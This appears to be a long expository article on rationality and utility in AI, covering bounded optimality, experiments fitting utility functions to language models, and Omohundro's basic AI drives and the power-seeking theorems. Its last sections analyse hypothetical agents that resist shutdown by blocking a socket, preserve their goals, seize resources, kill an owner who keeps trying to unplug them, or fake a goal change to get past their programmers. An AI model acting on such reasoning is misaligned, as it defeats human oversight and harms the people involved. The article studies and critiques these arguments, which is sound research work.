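R_t = argmax Σ U(S_1, …, S_N) × P(S_1, …, S_N | A_1, …, A_(t−1), A_t, R_(t+1), …, R_N)

The full form separates the actions after the bar into those already taken, the action A_t under consideration, and the later ones, R_(t+1) to R_N, which the machine will choose by the same rule. The machine therefore assumes that it will respond sensibly to whatever it learns, which can change what it does now. Suppose the missile battery has not yet received its radar reading and still gives the missile a 10% chance of hitting the town. Firing now has an expected cost of $106,000, and deciding now to hold fire has an expected cost of $60,000. The battery can also wait for the reading, and we assume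 that waiting does not spoil the shot. There is an 18% chance that the reading will show a steep track, in which case the battery will fire, at an expected cost of $130,000. Otherwise the chance of a hit drops to about 1.2%, and the battery will hold fire, at an expected cost of about $7,300. The probability-weighted average of these two costs is about $29,400, so waiting is best. A battery that expected to hold fire whatever the radar showed would put the expected cost of waiting at $60,000, the same as deciding now to hold fire, and would see no benefit in waiting.

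To get this result, the battery had to work out its later decisions before its present one. With many time steps, the machine has to do this for every situation it might reach. Omohundro estimates that a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where S is now the number of possible inputs at each time step and A the number of possible actions. There are S^N sequences of inputs and A^N sequences of actions, and each sequence has N entries to process. With 10 inputs, 10 actions and 10 time steps, the total is 10 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 10^21. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years. An eleventh time step would multiply the work by 110, so a computer a hundred times faster could not plan even one time step further ahead in the same time.

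Some problems take much less computation because the current state of the world contains everything relevant to the future, as a chess position nearly does. The machine can then calculate the value of each state once and reuse it, so a problem with 10 time steps, 100 states and 10 actions takes about a million calculations. But the number of states is often enormous, as it is in chess, and a machine with a noisy radar cannot determine which state it is in.

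### Rationally-shaped systems

A rationally-shaped system is Omohundro's model of the best affordable substitute. In Omohundro's slides on the subject, the limited machine has an internal state M, which holds whatever it remembers. A transition rule T combines the previous state with the new input to produce the next state, M_t = T(S_t, M_(t−1)). An action rule A then gives an action for each state. The designer considers a class C of such machines, all within the same limits on memory and time, and chooses

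(T, A) = argmax over C of Σ U(S_1, …, S_N) × P(S_1, …, S_N | A(M_1), …, A(M_N))

The sum has the same form as before, but the designer maximises it once, when choosing the machine. U and P are the designer's, and the finished machine may contain neither, just as a thermostat contains no estimate of how much its owner dislikes the cold.

Omohundro applies this model beyond engineering. In his account, evolution shapes organisms, the economy shapes corporations, and a self-improving AI system shapes its own successors.

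The best kind of machine depends on how much computation is available. With almost none, the best machine takes the same action every time. For the missile battery, the best constant action is to hold fire, at an expected cost of $60,000 per missile. With slightly more computation, the machine can respond to its current input. Firing whenever the track is steep lowers the expected cost to $29,400 and requires only a two-line table.

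The next stage is simple learning, which is useful when the designer does not know some feature of the environment. For example, a machine facing two levers with unknown payouts should try both for a while and then stay with the better one. Omohundro's later stages are, in order, memory of particular episodes, deliberation with a model of the world, meta-reasoning (deciding what is worth thinking about), self-improvement, and full rationality. This order is only a tendency, because a constant action is already fully rational in a simple enough environment.

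Omohundro plots the utility of the best possible machine at each level of resources. The curve never falls, because a machine can leave extra resources unused, and it usually flattens as the easy gains run out. Even with perfect predictions of where missiles would land, a battery would have an expected cost of $16,000 per missile, because one interception in ten fails. Better predictions can therefore save at most $13,400 per missile compared with the two-line table. The designer should stop adding resources when the next unit costs more than it gains. That point comes early in a simple environment, which would help to explain why insects with tiny brains survive alongside mammals.

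The same reasoning applies inside a machine. A designer should divide a resource among subsystems so that one more unit would add the same utility in each. If one more unit would add more utility in one subsystem than in another, moving a unit from the second to the first would increase total utility.

Suppose the battery's computer has 10 units of processing power to divide between two programs, tracking and planning. Tracking saves 40√x thousand dollars per attack if it gets *x* units, and planning saves 20√y thousand dollars if it gets *y*. Additional power is then worth 20/√x thousand dollars per unit in tracking and 10/√y in planning.

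| Units for tracking | Units for planning | Value of more tracking (per unit) | Value of more planning (per unit) | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $8,900 | $4,500 | $134,200 |
| 8 | 2 | $7,100 | $7,100 | $141,400 |
| 9 | 1 | $6,700 | $10,000 | $140,000 |

The best split is 8 units for tracking and 2 for planning, where the two values are equal. If more processing power costs $5,000 per unit, the designer should keep buying until both values fall to $5,000, at 16 units for tracking and 4 for planning.

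The rule depends on diminishing returns. If a planning program achieves nothing until it has six units, its first unit appears worthless, and a designer who moves one unit at a time would never give the program any.

### Bounded optimality

In the 1990s, Stuart Russell had already proposed a similar standard with the computer scientist Devika Subramanian. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that AI had relied on a definition of rationality that no real program could satisfy. They compared four standards:

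- Perfect rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as if calculation took no time.
- Calculative rationality requires only that the machine eventually return the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the correct move but may take 10^50 times too long.
- Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. Working out how much to think also takes time, however, and can be harder than the original problem.
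- Bounded optimality requires the best program for a given machine and environment.

Their definition is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where M is now the machine's hardware, L_M is the set of all programs that can run on it, and V is the expected utility that program *l* achieves in the environments E. Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which.

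"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" uses the example of a mail sorter that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. The sorter has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, where quality is the expected reward for acting on the result. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. Running all three in order has a value of 0.25. The first procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, so the sorter uses the first result if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds (0.5 × 0.2) and the second if it falls later (0.3 × 0.5). The third would finish at 14 seconds, after any possible deadline.

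By the same method, the most accurate procedure on its own scores only 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, because it usually misses the deadline. The 5-second procedure on its own scores 0.25, and no other program built from the three procedures does better. It is therefore optimal, even though it will make mistakes by the standard of perfect rationality, misreading some letters that the slower procedure would have read correctly.

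Limits can also change behaviour in ways that adding errors to a model of ideal behaviour would not capture. Suppose the two towns from the radar example face the same decision every year for a fixed number of years. If both are perfectly rational, the only equilibrium is for neither ever to pay. Neither has a reason to pay in the last year, so neither has a reason to pay in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory in games of this kind. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

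Both bounded optimality and Omohundro's model leave out the computation needed to find the best machine. Omohundro assumes a fully rational designer, who must then do the impossible calculation instead of the machine. If machines have only ten internal states, ten inputs and ten actions, the transition rule must specify a next state for each of 100 combinations of state and input, which allows 10^100 different rules. There are 10^10 possible action rules, so the class contains 10^110 designs. Running any one of them takes two table look-ups per step, but comparing them all would take far more computation than the original 10^21 steps. The model does not guarantee that a designer with limited computation will find the best design.

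Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty by narrowing the problem. For programs that run a fixed list of procedures, as in the mail sorter, they can construct the best program and prove it is the best. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if it can match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey the field and conclude that bounded optimality is arguably the best framework but is often difficult to attain. They consider the older idea of bounded rationality more realistic, although its agents accept the first option that is good enough and so sometimes miss the best outcome.

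### Fitting utility functions to language models

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge number of examples to continue text. Developers usually train it further to answer requests, but they do not write a utility function into it. Training shapes the model by adjusting, in small steps, the numbers inside a network of fixed size so that its outputs score better, with no guarantee of reaching the best model. The score also does not necessarily measure good decisions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that these models can appear irrational because researchers evaluate them by standards that differ from their training goals.

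Researchers can still test whether a model's choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of events to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability of each choice.

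They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats the utility of each event as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another event has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. The better such predictions match choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences.

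The fit improved as models grew larger. In the largest ones, the probability that the preferences among three events formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. In larger models, the utility fitted to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected-utility rule requires. This held even when the question did not state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates.

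Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 small scenarios in which one event makes another more or less likely. Larger models more consistently valued the first event as a means to the second, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A simple formula could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and it did so more accurately for larger models. This makes it less likely that the utilities are only a statistical summary that corresponds to nothing in the network.

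Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They treat a model that gives more decisive answers as having more complete preferences, but the only permitted answers were "A" and "B", so a model with a preferential gap could not show it. This design therefore cannot measure Thornley's distinction between indifference and a gap.

In one of their results, larger models are also further from the economists' ideal. They offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. Larger models' answers better fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models place considerable weight on the future. Hyperbolic discounting can also make plans inconsistent. For example, an agent that divides each reward by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives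 prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which is worth only $958 to it. If both dates are a year further away, the values are $455 and $479, and it prefers the larger sum. If it applies the same curve again a year later, it will switch to the $1,000 without having learned anything new, and might pay to switch.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

*Utility Engineering* estimates the exchange rates AI models place between human lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives there, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

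*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison between countries with the same model, GPT-4o, but different answer options. When the model had to choose from four answers, each favouring one of the two countries, it again ranked some countries above others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so for 100% of the pairs, and all 11 countries received the same score.

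This undermines the exchange rates as a description of what GPT-4o would do when free to treat people equally. It does not show that the forced choices were random, since random choices would also have averaged out to equal scores. The model may have learned to answer "No preference" to questions about human lives, while some weaker association determines its choice when that answer is unavailable. Adding one life to one side could help test whether the model values all lives equally, because a model that does should give up its neutral answer when one country has eleven lives at stake and the other has ten.

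Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on more ordinary questions. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the populations of different countries. In a simulated hiring task, models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters substantially changed the results, especially for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook.

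People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, so Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options. This does not remove any effect of the set of permitted answers, which was the same in every question. A utility function fitted to one format may therefore reflect the format as well as the model.

### Newer models and harder tests of coherence

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) confirms that many models rank options consistently. It reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Completeness was near-perfect for most models, but some did not treat two identical portfolios alike, which suggests that position or labelling affected their choices.

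The models also failed a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a model chooses A twice as often as B when only those two are available, it should still choose A twice as often as B when option C is added. Because the models failed this condition, probabilities fitted to their choices between pairs of options may not predict their choices from longer lists. The condition is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

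Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. After checking the ladders with people and another language model, they kept 100. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and used curves to show how often the model chose each step. A curve passed their strictest test if the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. It would fail if, for example, the model chose the fourth step 50% of the time and the fifth 48%.

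The table gives the share of curves that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip fails a curve. If the seven choice rates were in random order without ties, only one curve in 5,040 would pass, so even the lowest score reflects considerable order. The differences between the columns are more informative than the absolute scores. Reasoning improved all three models, as one would expect if coherence requires computation. Size had no consistent effect, which limits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale. But their 23 models covered a much wider range of ability, so coherence could still generally grow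 with scale despite the irregular pattern within one family.

Asking for amounts instead of rankings reveals other inconsistencies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied software that asks a language model how much a particular person would pay for something. If the model answers $30 for an umbrella and $20 for a hat, consistency requires it to answer $10 for exchanging the hat for the umbrella. An answer of $15 would still rank the umbrella above the hat, but no single set of values would fit all three amounts. Ford and colleagues compared the models' answers with the best-fitting consistent utility function and concluded that no single function could faithfully summarise them. These answers are judgements about someone else's preferences and don't measure the model's own, but their inconsistency matters for any agent that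 buys or negotiates on a person's behalf.

### Tests of economic reasoning

An agent with coherent preferences must also work out which action serves them. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided this ability into 64 elements, from arithmetic and transitivity to choosing the best response to another player. They wrote multiple-choice questions for 49 elements, graded them by difficulty from 1 to 13, and tested 14 models. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, was excellent up to grade 5, decent up to grade 7, and no better than guessing from grade 9.

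The following year, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to supply and demand, where no single agent can move the market price. It identified 58 elements and tested 27 models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, was the most accurate on each of the 13 elements it was tested on. It did well even on maximising profit, where the other models scored close to chance.

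When the other models made errors, they had often correctly solved a different problem. One task was to find the cheapest way for a consumer to reach a given level of utility. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead found the most utility the consumer could get from a given budget, which is a more familiar textbook exercise. A user who cannot check the derivation might easily accept such an answer.

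Raman and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took a shortcut on multiple-choice questions about how much labour or capital would maximise profit. The models inserted each listed answer into the profit formula and picked the one with the highest result. When GPT-4o had to reason before seeing the options, its accuracy on this task fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, two points above guessing. When the models had to produce the number without any options, none exceeded 10% accuracy, though the researchers did not run o1-preview in this format.

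They regard the shortcut as a way around the economic reasoning they wanted to test. But calculating the value of each available option and taking the best fits the definition of rational action exactly. The shortcut failed when the options were missing, which shows that Omohundro's formula assumes a complete list of possible actions, whereas a real agent often has to think of them first.

All the models in both tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and o1-preview's lead suggests that training models to reason removed some of the weaknesses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can calculate. The tests still help separate skill from motive, since a model can solve every problem about maximising profit without tending to seek profit.

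### From fitted utilities to action

A fitted utility function summarises a set of choices and predicts further choices of the same kind. To learn whether it guides action, researchers have to observe something other than the answers they used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues partly did this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, that is well above chance, but the models were still stating preferences rather than acting on them.

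*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) works in the opposite direction, inferring from decisions the costs that would make them rational. In the missile battery example, firing costs $100,000 and prevents 90% of the expected damage, so a battery that fires whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 18.5% is acting as if a hit costs $600,000. If it fires only above 50%, the implied cost is about $222,000, even if its manual gives a different figure. Language models often misdescribed the costs that their own decisions implied. Those costs also changed substantially when the prompt included the model's own stated probability. A rational agent would already have used that probability, so reading it again should make no difference. Utility and belief were therefore not the separate, stable parts of the decision that the theory assumes.

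The most direct test is whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the pairs of texts without seeing the outcomes.

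Zhou and Ackerman made other changes to the prompts for comparison. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the first version in each row.

| Versions compared | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

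The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second rules out two simple explanations for this, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges could not recognise better work. The last shows that a stated consequence can affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this effect may come from that training rather than from each model's own ranking.

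In these models, a ranking that predicted choices almost perfectly had no detectable effect on effort, whereas a person who ranked one charity far above another would probably work harder for it. Other behaviour may be more closely connected to the models' rankings. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising on donations is much more like the original choice between outcomes than writing a good translation is.

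The competition was also only a line in a prompt, and the model could not check that a sponsor existed. Omohundro's forecast concerns systems that act over many steps and could bring about an outcome directly. An experiment on single pieces of writing cannot rule out that fitted utilities would predict such a system's actions, but after this experiment, the forced choices alone no longer justify assuming that they would.

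## How a utility maximiser is expected to behave

In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro warned that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. His forecast rests on incentives, so it has to hold even for a goal, such as winning at chess, that seems to have nothing to do with power. Other researchers have since turned parts of his argument into theorems, which show how much the forecast depends on the robot's goal, its surroundings and how it weighs future rewards against immediate ones.

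### The chess robot

In his slides, Omohundro gives the robot a utility function equal to the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. The function has no term for survival, money or people. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games against opponents rated 2,000, for a utility of 2 million, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will unplug it for good tonight. If the robot does nothing, its expected utility is 1 million. It can reduce the chance to 10% by blocking the socket, but this takes time in which it would have won 10 games. Blocking the socket therefore gives an expected utility of 90% of 1.98 million, or about 1.78 million, so it is the rational action.

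The robot can reach this result without fearing death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain the logic to friends.

A drive is only a tendency, however, and drawbacks and risks can outweigh it. Suppose that blocking the socket works only 30% of the time, and that otherwise the owner notices the attempt and scraps the robot. Resistance then has an expected utility of 594,000, which is lower than that of leaving the socket alone, so the robot should do nothing.

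The same kind of calculation produces the other drives:

- Keeping its goal: if someone changes the utility function so that it also rewards checkers, the robot will play less chess. Its present utility function counts this as a loss, so it has a reason to resist the change.
- Gaining resources: money buys chess books and tutors, and more computing power allows deeper search.
- Copying itself: several robots can win more games than one, and losing any one of them matters less.
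- Improving itself: a better search algorithm takes effort once but helps in every later game.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) follows these incentives to an extreme. If the owner keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill the owner, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. For the same reason, it may break into computers and rob banks. It will also trade when that takes fewer resources than other ways of getting what it needs, and it may seek peace with an opponent too strong to defeat.

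A chess-playing robot that has copies of itself still has reason to protect itself because, as Omohundro points out, it can be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of theirs. And if its utility function counts only games that the original machine wins, a copy is useful only as an assistant.

Designers might try to block these behaviours one at a time. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a robot that cannot access its own machine code, or that has a built-in aversion to changing it. The robot could build a second machine to run an improved program, or add a layer of software on top of its original code and improve only that layer. Each barrier leaves the incentive in place, so a capable system would look for a way around it.

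### What the theorems assume

Omohundro condenses the argument into four theorems: rational systems will not change their utility functions, will resist attempts by others to change them, will resist shutdown, and will seek more resources. His slides give no proofs, but they list the assumptions:

- The mind is external to the environment. The robot's program and utility function are not among the things that its actions affect in the ordinary course of play.
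- Utility is a function on the environment. The robot values games that it wins on the board, and not the number in an internal register that counts its wins. A robot that valued the register could simply raise the number, which researchers call wireheading.
- Self-modification costs utility. Without some cost, the robot might rewrite itself in cases where the change makes no difference to its chess.
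- Actions are effective and cost utility. The robot can do something about the plug, but it will not act when it has nothing to gain.

The theorem about shutdown doesn't fit well with a model that places the agent's mind outside its environment, because the owner has to be able to reach the machine to unplug it. A model of shutdown therefore needs an extra rule that certain events in the environment end the agent's ability to act. The theorem also applies only when further activity would serve the agent's goal. A robot whose only goal is to win one game before noon gains nothing from running in the afternoon, unless it doubts that it has won.

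Omohundro gave three exceptions to goal preservation in his 2008 talk. They all arise because a real machine stores its utility function in the physical world, contrary to the assumption that its mind is outside that world. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the machine for the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. The second is a machine so short of storage that it gains by deleting parts of the function it never expects to use. The third, which Omohundro found more interesting and credited to Carl Shulman, is a machine in a conflict. It may add a term that values retaliation even when the machine loses a lot by retaliating, then reveal the change to deter attackers.

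By 2013, he had added cases in which a system gives up part of its goal to save the rest. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. In these cases, the threat of shutdown makes a system more willing to change its goal.

### When changing its goal helps an agent

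*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. It identifies three conditions that would account for most cases: the machine expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old utility function; it cares how other agents will treat it; and those agents can observe at least part of its utility function.

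One example is a game between a machine and a person called Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The machine promises her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose the machine's utility is 10 if she plays Nice and 0 if she plays Mean, and giving her the reward lowers it by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, rewarding her would only reduce the machine's utility from 10 to 7, so it will break its promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, and the machine gets 0.

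Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise. Giving Alice the reward lowers its utility by 3 and breaking the promise lowers it by 5, so Alice can expect it to give the reward. She plays Nice, and the machine ends up with 7 by its original utility function. A similar change can make a threat credible. In repeated dealings, a reputation for honesty might achieve the same result without changing the machine's goal, but the machine may gain enough from one betrayal to outweigh the lost reputation.

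Miller and colleagues conclude that how much a machine changes its goal depends on the competition. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal for their benefit. If there are a few powerful agents, it will probably make some changes. If it has many equally capable rivals, it may have to give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

A story about a machine that wants only to make paperclips illustrates the argument. The machine expects its programmers to switch it off, so it changes its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips and makes its code easier to inspect. Faking the change would have served its original goal better. The safety benefit therefore depends on people still being able to switch the machine off and check that its new goal is genuine.

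The paperclip machine still uses its old goal to judge the new one, as Omohundro's argument requires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge that requirement in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. For example, a student who no longer wants to be a doctor is not irrational to skip the medical exam.

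This objection is serious if rationality only means choosing suitable means to whatever goals one has at the time, but it has less force against an expected-utility maximiser. The chess robot's utility function covers future games, and the robot still has this function when it decides whether to rewrite itself, so switching to checkers is the worse action.

### Using a region the agent doesn't care about

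*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a simple mathematical version of Omohundro's argument about resources. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it picks the sequence of actions with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility.

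Their small example is the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. Turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent values 1s and gives each region a weight.

Suppose there are two regions of three bits. The agent's own region starts as 1, 0, 0, and the agent gives it a weight of 1. People live in the other region, which starts as 1, 1, 0. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, the most it can do is burn one of its own 0s and use the energy to turn the other into a 1, which gives it two 1s. If it burns two of the people's bits instead, it can turn both of its 0s into 1s and have three. An agent that gives the people's region a weight of zero will do this, because burning their bits doesn't lower its utility.

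The table shows a best result for different weights.

| Weight on the people's region | Final state of the people's region | Final state of the agent's region | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X, X, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, X, 0 | 7 |

An agent that cares about the region may therefore still interfere with it. With a weight of 0.5, the agent burns two of the people's bits, and with a weight of 2, it gives up one of its own bits to set all of theirs to 1. If the people wanted to keep 1, 1, 0, they would not get it under any of these weights.

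Some actions eventually return the resources they use, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if such actions in a region supply resources that make a better result possible elsewhere, every optimal strategy for an agent indifferent to that region takes resources from it. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

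Powerful machines could use energy from both Earth and space, so they would not necessarily ignore people just because space contains far more of it. Anyone who argues that a machine would leave Earth alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They also expect a maximiser to trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

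They say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and that their agent is unrealistically well informed, since it knows the consequences of every action. The agent also stands outside the universe, so the model can represent its death only through an added rule. Another simplification, that utility depends only on the final state, favours their conclusion because the agent loses nothing by taking longer. A robot that must deliver milk as soon as possible has much less reason to stop and build solar panels.

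### Why most rewards favour staying on

Benson-Tilsen and Soares study what an agent with a given utility function will do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal for most goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives the next step's reward relative to the present one, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

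They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards. R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

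Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3.

"Most goals" also has an exact meaning, based on every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, it is optimal for at least as many of these versions as the alternative. Suppose an agent can go left to shutdown or right to two rooms, either of which it can stay in for ever. Shutdown and the two rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible arrangements. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited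 future will go wherever the reward is 3, which is shutdown in two arrangements and a room in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, it would choose shutdown in 1% of arrangements.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and apply it to Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including most that are unrelated to the game's score.

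The theorems apply only if the agent acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states and can see which state it is in. The options after one action must also include a copy of the options after the other, once the states have been relabelled. The agent's patience matters too, because at γ = 0 it considers only the next reward. If the rewards are random, it is then equally likely to turn left or right at the fork. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

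Even where the conditions hold, counting arrangements equally does not show how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. A utility function over whole histories could favour any route through the fork, as with the circling traveller.

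### Having resources and pursuing them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses that freedom to test the forecast. He first separates the claim that resources would be useful from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also separates these claims. Predicting behaviour requires the claim about pursuit, which depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

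One reply is that a superintelligent machine could gain resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize more computers. He says formal models often exclude such preferences because they describe outcomes without including which action the agent took.

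Gallow therefore lets the agent care about everything, including its own actions, and draws its desires at random. Each possible world has the same average desirability, is equally likely to fall above or below that average, and has a desirability independent of the others. In any one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer action A to action B as B to A. For example, if we know only that its desires are random, we have no more reason to expect it to seize a power station than to leave it alone.

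When an agent with random desires has three or more actions to choose from, an action with one certain result is more likely to be best, and also more likely to be worst, than an action with many possible results. This is because averaging over many results pulls an action's expected utility towards the middle. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being best, instead of a third each. This bias need not favour self-preservation, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by surviving.

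For sequences of decisions, Gallow finds that an agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that allow it more choices later. The first bias supports Omohundro's prediction about goal preservation. The second is partly consistent with the findings of Turner and colleagues, but having more choices is not the same as gaining resources or surviving. Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

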